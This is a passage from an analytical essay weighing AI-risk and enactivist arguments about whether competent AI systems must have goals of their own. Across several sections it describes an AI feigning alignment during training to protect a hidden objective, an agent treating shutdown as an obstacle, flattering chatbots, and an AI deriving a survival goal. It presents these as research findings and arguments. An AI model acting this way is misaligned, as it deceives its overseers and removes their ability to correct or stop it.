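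A goal in this framework is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent has a maximum goal depth, *n*, and a failure rate, *δ*. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. The environment has a fixed, finite set of states, and its rules never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach every state from every other.

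Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues give a procedure for extracting an estimate, *P̂*, from the agent's choices alone, and prove that its error has a limit:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Suppose that a sticking door opens on 20% of tries and the agent's failure rate is also 20%. If the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of the door's chance of opening is off by at most about 6 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is off by at most about 0.6 points. An agent that can handle very long tasks must therefore have a very accurate model, even if it often fails.

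The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot must try the door 100 times and can succeed either by getting more than *r* openings or by getting *r* or fewer. A capable robot will choose the first goal if *r* is 5 and the second if *r* is 50. An ideal robot switches when *r* reaches about 20, so someone who sees only its choices can work out that the door opens about 20% of the time.

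This works only for agents that can look ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if its choices provide no information about the probabilities. To open the door right now, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to settings where the agent can't see everything and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. Neither result covers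 a large world, where nobody can list the states in advance.

The theorem supports part of the planning argument by showing that long-range success requires knowing what leads to what. Unlike the coherence arguments, it assumes only that the agent is competent, not that its preferences are consistent. But it doesn't show whether the agent has a goal of its own, because somebody else supplies *ψ*. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

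Anyone who has an accurate model of the world can use it to pursue any goal, good or bad. Yudkowsky told Ngo that it would be hard to build a system that drives red cars well but couldn't easily learn to drive blue ones. Christiano doubts that a system wants X if it can answer equally well how to achieve X and how to achieve Y. But that ability also means that if the system acquired a goal, from its training or from a malicious user, it would already be good at pursuing it.

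### Which part does the wanting?

AI companies often put a language model inside an ordinary program that does what the hospital staff did each morning. The program stores the instruction "Find out why infections have doubled", sends it to the model with the latest results, carries out the action the model suggests, and repeats. Suppose it does this 400 times and finds the cause. The model may have kept no memory between requests, and the program, which stored the goal, can't reason. Neither would have found the cause alone, but together they got past every obstacle, so in the behaviourist sense the system as a whole wanted the answer.

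Living things divide up the work too. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a cat's visual cortex recognises a mouse without trying to catch it, while the whole cat does try. One of Soares's readers compared a language model to a calculator inside a larger machine. The calculator remains a tool even if the machine pursues a goal. *Machine wanting* (2013) proposes that all goal-directed systems have a nested structure, in which a smaller entity moves within a larger one that directs it. The model and the program fit this description quite well, because the stored instruction brings the model back to the infections whenever a result leads it away from them.

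The hospital can test whether the goal is in the stored instruction or in the model by changing the instruction to "Halve the laundry bill." If the system pursues the new goal just as persistently, the infections mattered only because of the instruction, and anyone who can edit the instruction can change what the system wants. If the system keeps drifting back to the infections, or toward something nobody asked for, the model has a want of its own. Soares's argument gives no reason to expect one result over the other, because the system completes its first task either way.

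When people ask the AI the questions themselves, they are part of the system that wants the answers. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity solves big scientific problems through tenacious individuals and institutions, and they doubt that any mind could match humanity's output without some tenacity. But an institution can be tenacious even if most of its members aren't. A hospital, for example, can pursue an investigation for years while most of its staff work their shifts and go home. The planning argument shows that something has to keep returning to the target, but not that this has to be the AI.

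How much of this the AI has to do depends on the size of each step. The staff do most of the steering if they ask only which drain to swab next. But if they ask for the cause of the infections and expect an answer in an hour, the AI may have to run a whole investigation, including false starts and dead ends, before it replies. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another supplement to the book, argues that even an AI that only makes predictions would probably need internal parts that steer its attention toward what matters most for predicting a complicated world.

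Steering of this kind can be very narrow. A chess program will find its way to checkmate against almost any defence, but if its opponent turns the board over, it does nothing, because it considers only chess moves. It seems better to say that the program wants to win in a very small world than to take this as proof that it doesn't want to win, as one of Soares's critics did. An AI that runs the ward investigation for months can't keep to such a small world, since it has to deal with staff changes, lost swabs and computer failures. Soares warns that such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle to get around. That doesn't follow from its competence alone, because developers could train it to resume work after a power cut and stop when a person tells it to. But they would have to teach it the difference, since both events interrupt the task in the same way.

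## Would training and competition select for systems with goals?

AI-risk theorists argue that even if a competent system without goals is possible, the processes that produce competent systems may mostly produce ones with goals. Similarly, basketball players don't have to be tall, but coaches choose players who win games, and most of those players are tall. A tendency of this kind would be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. How strong the tendency is depends on the process, and training, commerce and biological evolution each select for different things.

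### Goals that nobody wrote

Developers choose a measure of success for a neural network, and a training algorithm makes many small adjustments to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training keeps the adjustments that improve the network's score, but neither the developers nor the algorithm specifies how the network should earn that score.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that pursues an objective of its own. They distinguish a system's purpose from any objective it pursues. A bottle cap is for keeping water in, but the designer, not the cap, searched for ways to do that. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside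 it. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

This condition is stricter than wanting in the behaviourist sense, because it depends on a system's inner workings. A large enough set of reflexes might meet the behaviourist definition without searching for anything.

One reason training might favour search is that search is compact. A general method for finding a way through mazes can take less space than a list of every turn in one very long maze, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. The other reason is variety. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training process with a fixed budget *P* and a network that must handle *N* situations, each calling for completely different behaviour. Building an internal search of strength *x* costs *f*(*x*). The rest of the budget pays for ready-made responses, and training has to divide it among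 all the situations, whereas the network can use its search at full strength every time. The total available in each situation is therefore

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 20*x*. With 10 situations, ready-made responses alone provide 100 units in each, while spending the whole budget on search provides 50. With 100 situations, ready-made responses provide 10 units in each and search still provides 50. So search provides more once the tasks are varied enough.

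Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and describe pressures in the other direction. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Developers often use far more computing power to train a network than to run it, which favours working out solutions before the network is used. Training also moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

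If search does appear, its objective only has to agree with the developers' measure on the training examples. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may learn to seek either doors or red things. Its behavior won't show which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

In 2019 this was a theory with no working examples. Researchers have since found evidence of internal search in networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that a network could learn to form plans and act on them without a built-in planning procedure. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of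 how the network does this. It marks possible routes on an internal grid that matches the board, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, the last few steps fade and another route can emerge. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that hold these routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

The Sokoban network plans toward the targets, as its developers intended. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide better evidence of unintended preferences. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with another object. They then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training had never taught the agents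 how to choose between two goals, yet their choices were consistent enough that a score for each object, similar to a chess player's rating, correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing the scores. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, and preferences from the first round of training survived the second.

The Sokoban network searches for ways to reach a goal its developers intended. The maze agents have preferences nobody intended, but they may be drawn to crosses without planning, since Brown and Young measured their choices and not what happened inside them. So neither experiment shows a system searching for ways to reach an unintended goal.

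Even persistent, successful behaviour does not establish what goal is behind it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that very different predictions about what AIs will want can be justified in the same way, by arguing that an AI with the predicted motivation would behave in ways that training rewards. Suppose developers grade an AI on thousands of practice investigations before a hospital uses it. An AI that wants to find causes will do well, but so will one that wants high grades or one that has a large stock of good habits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers the desire for reward a natural hypothesis because such a desire is simple and requires no roundabout reasoning.

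*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which an AI has some other objective, understands that it is in training, and behaves as its developers wish so that they won't change that objective. All four AIs could get the same grades and then act very differently on the ward. So training may well select for persistence without selecting for any particular goal, or even for having a single goal.

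### What buyers pay for

Companies also select among AI systems, by trying different products and continuing to build the ones customers find useful enough to buy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this favours "agentic planning" (making consequentialist plans and carrying them out), mainly because so many valuable tasks seem to need it. Such planning may also be the easiest way to get abilities that don't strictly need it. He gives the example that if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would happily pay as much for fireproof ones.

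The writer Gwern Branwen makes a stronger case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea of "tool AI", had used Google Maps as a model of how a very capable system might work. It finds and displays the best route, and the driver decides what to do. Gwern replies that people want to be at their destination rather than to be given directions.

Keeping people in charge of each step also slows the work. Suppose an AI takes an hour to choose the next test on the hospital ward, and the staff take an hour to approve it. Even if the AI chose instantly, each step would still take an hour, so the investigation could go at most twice as fast. As the AI gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of each step, so removing it saves a larger share of the time. In chess tournaments where people could use computers, players at first chose most of the moves themselves.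 Later they picked among the computers' suggestions, and by around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as misclicks.

Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This argument assumes that the agent has already learned when acting isn't worthwhile, which may take a lot of experience. Gwern's examples of useful actions also include the attention mechanism that language models use. By that standard, a program that only translates sentences is an agent to some degree. Such a broad definition makes Gwern's claim easier to accept, but a translation program needn't have goals about anything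 outside the sentence.

Carlsmith warns against assuming that machines must do tasks the way humans do. People might have expected that writing complex code or playing the strategy game StarCraft would require high-level planning, but when he wrote, it was unclear whether the AI systems that did these things planned at all. He considers the record of such predictions "quite poor".

The commercial pressure to build agents is easy to see. Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses in which 99% were exploring or developing agents, though "exploring" is a low bar and "agent" has become a selling point. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and mentions similar announcements by Microsoft, xAI and Google.

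These customers want an AI that keeps going when the laboratory loses the swabs and drops the investigation when the hospital tells it to. No hospital would knowingly pay for an AI with goals of its own. Commercial competition therefore favours AIs that, in the behaviourist sense, want to achieve the goals customers assign. It would favour unintended goals only if they came with useful abilities and customers couldn't see them, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues raised about training.

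### Squirrels and birth control

Yudkowsky and Soares take their main example of selection producing goals from biology. Genes vary, and those that help organisms leave more descendants become common, along with the traits they build. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes how this gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts. To hoard as part of a plan to have descendants, a squirrel would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels needed to survive the winter long before any of them could have had a brain capable of this, and a simple urge was enough.

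Humans got their taste for sugar in a similar way. Sweetness was a good sign of nutritious food for their ancestors, and a liking for it was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplements add that people who persistently pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than people who lazed around. Persistent desires can therefore help with a task even if they aren't desires to succeed at it. They stop helping when circumstances change enough, as when people with a desire for sex invented birth control.

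Yudkowsky and Soares think training works much the same way, keeping whatever most easily improves behaviour. They suspect this is why some chatbots flatter their users, even those close to psychosis. Developers rewarded answers that people liked, and an impulse to flatter was an easy way to produce them.

But selection can also produce impressive results without much of a goal. The beaver was the most accomplished animal in *The Road to Wanting*, but a footnote in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* mentions experiments in which beavers plugged holes in response to the sound of running water and ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that evolution has tuned and aren't trying to achieve anything. Humans show that selection can produce a being with goals that differ from what it selected for,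 but we can't infer from one case how often that happens.

Evolution also differs from training in that it selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. This favors compact brain designs, and therefore general search procedures. Training sets each parameter directly, so it lacks that particular pressure. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and rest their case on other arguments.

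### Breeding instead of survival

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025; revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that selection on AI systems lacks the feature that gave animals their drives. An organism must survive long enough to reproduce, because its DNA is passed on only through an unbroken chain of physical copying. Every mental ability in animals evolved under that constraint. An AI system can influence its successors without preserving itself, because developers can delete it and reuse its code. Unlike bats, which can't acquire feathers from birds, AI systems can also be built with features from a rival company's design, copied from a published paper.

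Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. Farmers bred cows for milk and docility, and the cows became worse at surviving in the wild. Developers likewise select AI systems for usefulness to people, which he expects to produce "responsive agency", meaning a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and otherwise pursues nothing. He still thinks systems that are very good at pleasing people may harm them, as social media has done. Language models also learn from the writing of people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns. But he thinks behaviour acquired this way depends on context and is easier to change than a drive that evolution built the whole animal around.

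This is a strong reason not to expect a survival instinct by default, but a weaker reason not to expect goals. Drexler's original title overstates his essay, which accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only requires training to select for success at hard tasks, not for survival, and persistence helps with those tasks. For example, farmers bred border collies to be useful, but a border collie with no sheep will often try to herd children. However, breeders started with wolves, which already had drives of their own, while a network has none at the start of training.

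Drexler also says his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only one way of building capable AI that avoids this. That would be right if they claimed agency was unavoidable. To answer the claim that selection favours agents, he also has to show that people would choose the alternative.

### A scientist with nothing to achieve

The most detailed proposal for an alternative is the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

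On the hospital ward, such a system might give the sink drain and a new catheter each a 50% chance of being to blame. It could also predict that a swab from the drain would probably be positive if the drain were the cause and negative otherwise, while a test of the kitchen water would come out the same either way. Anyone can then see that the drain swab is worth taking. Bengio and colleagues conclude that designing good experiments doesn't require an agent, whereas Yudkowsky had treated the need to choose experiments as a reason to think that science involves planning toward a goal.

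There are several proposed ways to keep a system from developing goals during training. One is to use a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers, so the system gains nothing by influencing events. The objective would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, which leaves no room for a preference between equally good answers. When a forecast could affect its own accuracy, as an election forecast might, people can ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

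With limited computing power, though, a real network would only approximate that single best solution, and internal search may be a good way to do so. Carlsmith, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks that even a system that only predicts might benefit from some internal planning. Bengio and colleagues set out methods for reducing the risk that agency emerges. If those methods work, the system might search for good explanations, which is a kind of goal, without having any goals about the outside world.

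A Scientist AI could also work perfectly and still lose to its competitors. A hospital whose staff have to read the AI's probabilities, choose a test and send someone to take the swab may fall behind one whose AI arranges everything. Gwern thinks relying on tools is unstable because some people will choose agents and outcompete those who don't.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing the Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough. Because the check is automatic, it avoids most of the delay that makes human approval expensive. But agents would still be doing the work. Governments could also change what competition rewards. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely on cost but still put pilots in the cockpit because the law requires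 it.

If a Scientist AI could do everything an agent can, but more slowly and with more human labour, general competence would not strictly require agency in the AI. Most generally competent systems in use might still be agents, because customers preferred them. That supports only the weakest claim about agency, that it is likely to accompany competence, and whether it does would depend partly on prices and laws.

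### What the enactivists take from evolution

Enactivists also appeal to evolution, but to answer a different question. Selection can explain why squirrels hoard nuts, and why they would keep hoarding even if it stopped helping them reproduce, but not why going hungry is bad for a squirrel. To explain that, enactivists appeal to the organism's self-maintenance, which has to come before reproduction. Drexler likewise calls self-maintenance a precondition for everything else in evolution. On the enactivist view, natural selection refines the standards by which an organism lives, but it can do so only because organisms already have standards of their own by which they do well or badly.

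Some writers think this limits what AI can do. *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, a 2020 conference paper that is not itself enactivist, argues that a species' survival needs both shape its intelligence and are the proper measure of it. It concludes that AI developers would have to supply an equivalent and can't, so machines cannot be intelligent "in anything like the way" that animals are. But a machine could be intelligent in some other way and still find the source of the infections, since a hospital can judge its work by whether patients stop falling ill.

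## Do both arguments rest on the same fact about open-ended worlds?

Enactivists and AI-risk theorists agree that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to specify in advance. Soares infers that nobody can write out a complete plan for a very hard task, so something has to keep reasoning until the task is done. Jaeger infers that nobody can write out everything that might matter to a problem, so something has to work out first what the problem is. The two arguments are most alike on this point, but they depend on different kinds of surprise.

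### Omelettes, cars and chess

Jaeger takes the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage, who extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to events whose probabilities nobody knows. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) introduces the theory with the example of an omelette. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. These three acts and the egg's two possible states, good or rotten, give six outcomes, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage includes both possibilities in the states, which makes four states instead of two.

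In principle, the cook could keep adding questions until his list covered everything. He would then have only one decision to make, about how to live. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people couldn't even plan a picnic that way. He recommended following the proverb "Look before you leap" only inside a small world, a simplified problem that leaves out most of what could happen. Other decisions have to wait until they come up.

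Savage admitted that he could not say how to choose a small world, and suspected that it took judgment and experience that can't be reduced to exact rules. He also showed that a badly chosen one can mislead people even if their choices are consistent. Suppose Jones thinks he has a 50% chance of a holiday somewhere warm. A convertible would be worth 10 to him if he goes and 2 if he doesn't, so owning one is worth 6 on average. A ticket that wins the car only if he goes is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Someone who treats the car as a prize with one fixed value will divide 5 by 6 and conclude that Jones thinks he has an 83% chance of going. Jones's bets obey the axioms, but the small world leaves out the fact that a convertible is worth more to him in warm weather.

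Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to flat-earthers. Euclid's geometry works for a field, but on a globe the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Savage's axioms require a person's decisions to be consistent but don't require her beliefs to be accurate. She can make her decisions consistent only if she has considered in advance everything she might learn. If something happens that she never considered, Binmore thinks she should rethink the problem from scratch, and may reasonably change her mind in ways the usual rule for updating probabilities forbids.

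For Savage, everyone lives in a large world and makes decisions in small ones. Jaeger uses the terms to separate two kinds of system. Organisms live in a large world, while an algorithm exists in a small one that consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger and colleagues agree that organisms also need small worlds, and say that living beings constantly turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones. They think an organism does this for itself, whereas a programmer has to do it for an algorithm.

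Robots don't fit neatly on either side. In *Behavior Generation for the Real World*, Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026) describe a method for robots doing tasks such as putting a cube in a drawer. The robot keeps updating its model from its sensors. If it finds the drawer closed, opening the drawer becomes its next subgoal, although nobody wrote out that sequence of steps. They call the robot's model a small world and say that continuous sensing narrows the gap between it and the real one. They also say that their method can't exploit any regularity missing from the model. Like Savage's cook, the robot acts in a large world with the help of a small model.

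Chess shows how the two arguments differ. Savage thought that even a game of chess was too big for anyone to consider every possibility before the first move, and Soares uses chess to make the same point about plans. Soares's argument needs only a world with too many possibilities to write down, so it applies to chess. Jaeger's argument needs possibilities that nobody could list even with unlimited paper. Chess has none, because its rules define every position and every legal move, so for Jaeger it is a small world. Binmore agrees that games are small worlds "almost by definition".

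In the hospital ward example, a trillion sequences of test results would be enough for Soares's argument, while Jaeger's requires something like the new type of catheter that nobody suspects. Hard problems often involve the first kind of surprise. The claim that the second kind defeats algorithms is more controversial.

### What is an engine block for?

Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can know all of an object's uses beforehand, because they depend on who has the object, what that person wants and what else is available, and all of these keep changing. They don't claim that the uses are infinite. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use it to open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts.

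They add that one use of an object can't be deduced from another. A program could collect data forever on how well engine blocks hold down paper, and update its probabilities perfectly, without learning that engine blocks can open coconuts. They compare a program's world to a box of Lego, whose bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways but always by the same studs. If sticky tape and a cutter are added, nobody can list everything people might build.

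They then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. Moving around at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, or find that it can push the block to the left. It has no way to tell that the first discovery will help and the second won't. If the solution takes several steps of this kind, the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one, so it can't search by keeping whatever brings it closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck.

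However, they also describe how a program could work out the answer. It would need to know that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is specifically about using an engine block on a coconut, and each has many other uses. So the block's use for cracking coconuts follows from general knowledge about blocks and coconuts, though not from its use for holding down paper. Roli and colleagues say that this wouldn't count as discovering a new use, because the program's starting knowledge already implied it. By that standard, a person who reasoned from the same three facts wouldn't have discovered anything either.

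Roli and colleagues have a better point about properties that nobody knows yet. Until someone discovered uranium's radioactivity in 1896, chemists could not have deduced the uses that depend on it from what they already knew about uranium. But finding new properties is hard for people too, and Roli and colleagues attribute organisms' ability to do it to "semiosis", or the making of meaning. That term names the ability without explaining how it works, so it gives little reason to think that a machine must lack it.

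The enactivists consider the objection that neural networks learn categories nobody gave them. They reply that a learner without a goal would have nothing to look for, since every accidental pattern would matter equally. This is a good argument that learning needs a goal, but a network's designers supply one.

They also ask whether anyone could tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation, and admit that if nobody could, their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account of organisms explains more than the alternative, including how living things repair themselves. That may be a reason for biologists to accept it. But an imitation that did every task as well as a true agent would be generally competent. They also allow that algorithms may acquire "quite impressive and general abilities".

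### What is a piece of information worth?

Decision theorists have a definition of relevance that doesn't mention life or meaning. Information is relevant to a decision if having it could lead to a better choice, and they measure how relevant it is by its value:

value of information = expected utility with the information − expected utility without it.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route has a 0.7 probability of being clear, and gives a reward of 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The long route always gives a reward of 6. Without checking, the robot takes the short route, because its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the robot can check first, it takes the short route when it is clear and the long route when it isn't, so its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Checking therefore adds 8.8 − 7 = 1.8, and the robot should check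 if doing so reduces the reward by less than that.

The robot could also look at the colour of the corridor wall. Whatever the colour, it would take the short route and expect 7, so that information is worth nothing. *The Value of Information and Control*, part of a textbook on AI, gives the general rule that observing has zero value if the best decision is the same whatever the agent observes. It also says that the value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

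In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a closely related result, which Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* summarises as the advice to look before you leap if looking is free. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each thing it might find. Whatever it finds, it can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking, so on average looking can't make it worse off.

Now the robot has a different job, which is to bring a tin of paint that matches the wall. Suppose the wall is equally likely to be white or cream, and the robot scores 10 for the right tin and 0 for the wrong one. Its expected score is 5 if it doesn't look at the wall and 10 if it does, so learning the colour is now worth 5. If both tins are on the same shelf, a blocked corridor doesn't affect which one the robot should pick, so checking the corridor is worth nothing for that choice.

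Finally, if the robot's utility function assigns 4 to every outcome, it expects 4 with or without any piece of information, so nothing is worth finding out. This would also be true of a more intelligent robot with the same utilities.

Relevance requires a goal, as the teacup example suggested, but the formula works the same way wherever the utilities come from. Somebody assigned the robot a goal and then replaced it, and what was relevant changed immediately.

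Jaeger's remark that in a small world "everything and nothing is relevant at the same time" describes only the robot with constant utilities. He accepts that an algorithm's target function, which someone outside the algorithm has to supply, ranks the features of its world.

### Variables that nobody listed

The enactivists can reply that somebody had already solved the hard part of the example by telling the robot that there were two routes, that the short one might be blocked and that it could check. The formula ranks the pieces of information on a list, but can't add to the list. If a new catheter is missing from the model of the ward, the formula can't assign it any value, even zero.

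This is a serious limitation, and some decision theorists accept it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that intelligence may consist largely in the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, since decision theory takes that set as given. If the robot's model leaves out the chance of a blockage, the short route seems certain to yield 10, and both the long route and the check look pointless. If the model includes every disaster anyone could imagine, the robot may be unable to rule out either route.

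Good's proof also assumes that observations sort the possibilities into groups that don't overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she now gives an even number a probability of about 67%, but the number is odd. If the hand points to an even number, she will mistakenly favour odd. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is even, or for a similar bet on odd. Without looking, she gives each a 50% chance and buys neither, but if she looks, she buys the losing bet every time.

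This depends on a disputed view of blurred perception, on which she can't tell exactly what evidence she has. (If she could, she would realise that only a hand at 53 leaves those three possibilities.) If Ahmed and Salow are right, free information can do harm even when every possibility is on the list. Jaeger says that information in a large world is often ambiguous or misleading, and the clock example makes that claim precise. But the person looking at the clock is an organism with concerns of her own, and those concerns don't prevent her 60-cent loss.

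### Deciding what to think about

Thinking takes time too, so a system has to decide which possibilities to think about. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed rational metareasoning, in which a system treats each piece of thinking as an action. It weighs how much the thinking is expected to improve its choice against the downside, which is mostly the time the thinking takes.

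Suppose the delivery robot could use its old delivery records to work out whether the short route is clear. Knowing the answer is still worth 1.8. If going through the records takes time worth 1, the robot gains 0.8. If it takes time worth 3, the robot should set off without knowing.

The metareasoning answer to Fodor's question about when to stop thinking is that an agent should stop when further thought isn't expected to help enough to justify the time and effort. By this standard, Dennett's robot R2D1 was wrong to start proving that the colour of the walls doesn't matter, because working out such a proof is itself thinking, and its value is almost always zero.

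But the robot has to estimate the value of a thought before having it, and estimating also takes time. Russell and Wefald used quick, rough estimates based partly on how much similar calculations had helped before. At some level, then, the system relies on a learned habit instead of calculating further, as the regress of relevance already suggested. Their method also chooses only among calculations the system already knows how to do. Binmore writes that there is still no formal model of how best to use limited thinking power in a world too large to analyse in advance.

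### Can calculation replace curiosity?

Yudkowsky and Soares address something close to the enactivists' reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a supplement to their book. They want to show that a very capable AI need not share human emotions, and they start with curiosity because it seems so useful. Suppose someone notices an odd patch of dirt. She has no reason to think it matters, so if she calculated its value, she would apparently walk on. But she is curious, so she digs and finds buried treasure.

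They answer that a mind without curiosity could notice that people often benefit from information for reasons they didn't foresee. It could then adopt a policy of seeking such information when doing so takes little effort. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom but check discoloured ground only when it had time to spare, and it could adjust the policy as results came in. In a footnote, they concede that the textbook formula adds up the benefits of specific answers, but they say a mind that understands the general idea can also estimate how likely a kind of information is to be useful later.

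Suppose a robot following this policy has looked into 400 unusual stains on floors. Two of them led to something useful, worth 60 units each time, so the average value of looking into a stain has been 120/400 = 0.3 units. If effort is measured in the same units, the robot can decide that a glance requiring 0.1 is worthwhile and an inspection requiring 1 isn't, without a list of what a stain might mean.

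This is a good answer to the complaint that someone must list the possible benefits in advance. It still requires a way to notice that something is odd, but a system that makes predictions can do this by detecting when outcomes differ from them. The physicist Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 after uranium salts darkened photographic plates that he had left in a drawer. A machine that predicted faint images at most could have flagged the dark plates without a concept of radioactivity. Coming up with the concept would have been harder, but the machine would have had a specific anomaly to investigate.

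The policy helps less with the engine block, because a block that has sat on some papers for a year does nothing unexpected that would prompt the robot to look at it again. To find a new use for a familiar thing, a system has to start from what it needs and search its surroundings for something that might meet that need. Metareasoning can help it decide how long to keep searching, but a person or another process still has to produce the ideas.

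Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist that an AI will literally do these calculations. They think it might have drives of its own that serve some of the same purposes as curiosity, and expect only that these wouldn't closely resemble the human emotion. So they disagree with the phenomenologists about whether finding what matters takes anything like human caring, but they don't dispute that it takes a goal. An AI that didn't care how things turned out, even in the thin sense of preferring one outcome to another, would have no more reason to investigate the dirt than to leave it alone.

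Roli and colleagues think that people can tell what is relevant because they are "fragile, limited, mortal beings", whose needs give them a point of view. Needs do narrow a search. A thirsty castaway with a coconut and an engine block has reason to look for hard edges and ignore the block's serial number. But a robot instructed to open the coconut has the same reason. Thirst may make the castaway try longer, but she can't tell from being thirsty that the corner of the block will work.

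## Is self-preservation the root of an agent's goals or a by-product of them?

Enactivists treat the need to stay alive as the source of all an agent's other goals. AI-risk theorists treat survival as a means to whatever goals an agent already has. A castaway opening a coconut illustrates both relationships, since she needs the food to survive and must be alive to open it.

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine asked Geoffrey Hinton and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who are on opposite sides, about AI and survival. Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody tells it to survive, he said, "it will derive this goal." Di Paolo answered that a system that really cared "would care more fundamentally about existing" than about its owner's goals.

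The disagreement is partly the familiar one about what counts as wanting, but the two answers also lead to different predictions about what a machine would do.

### Survival as a means

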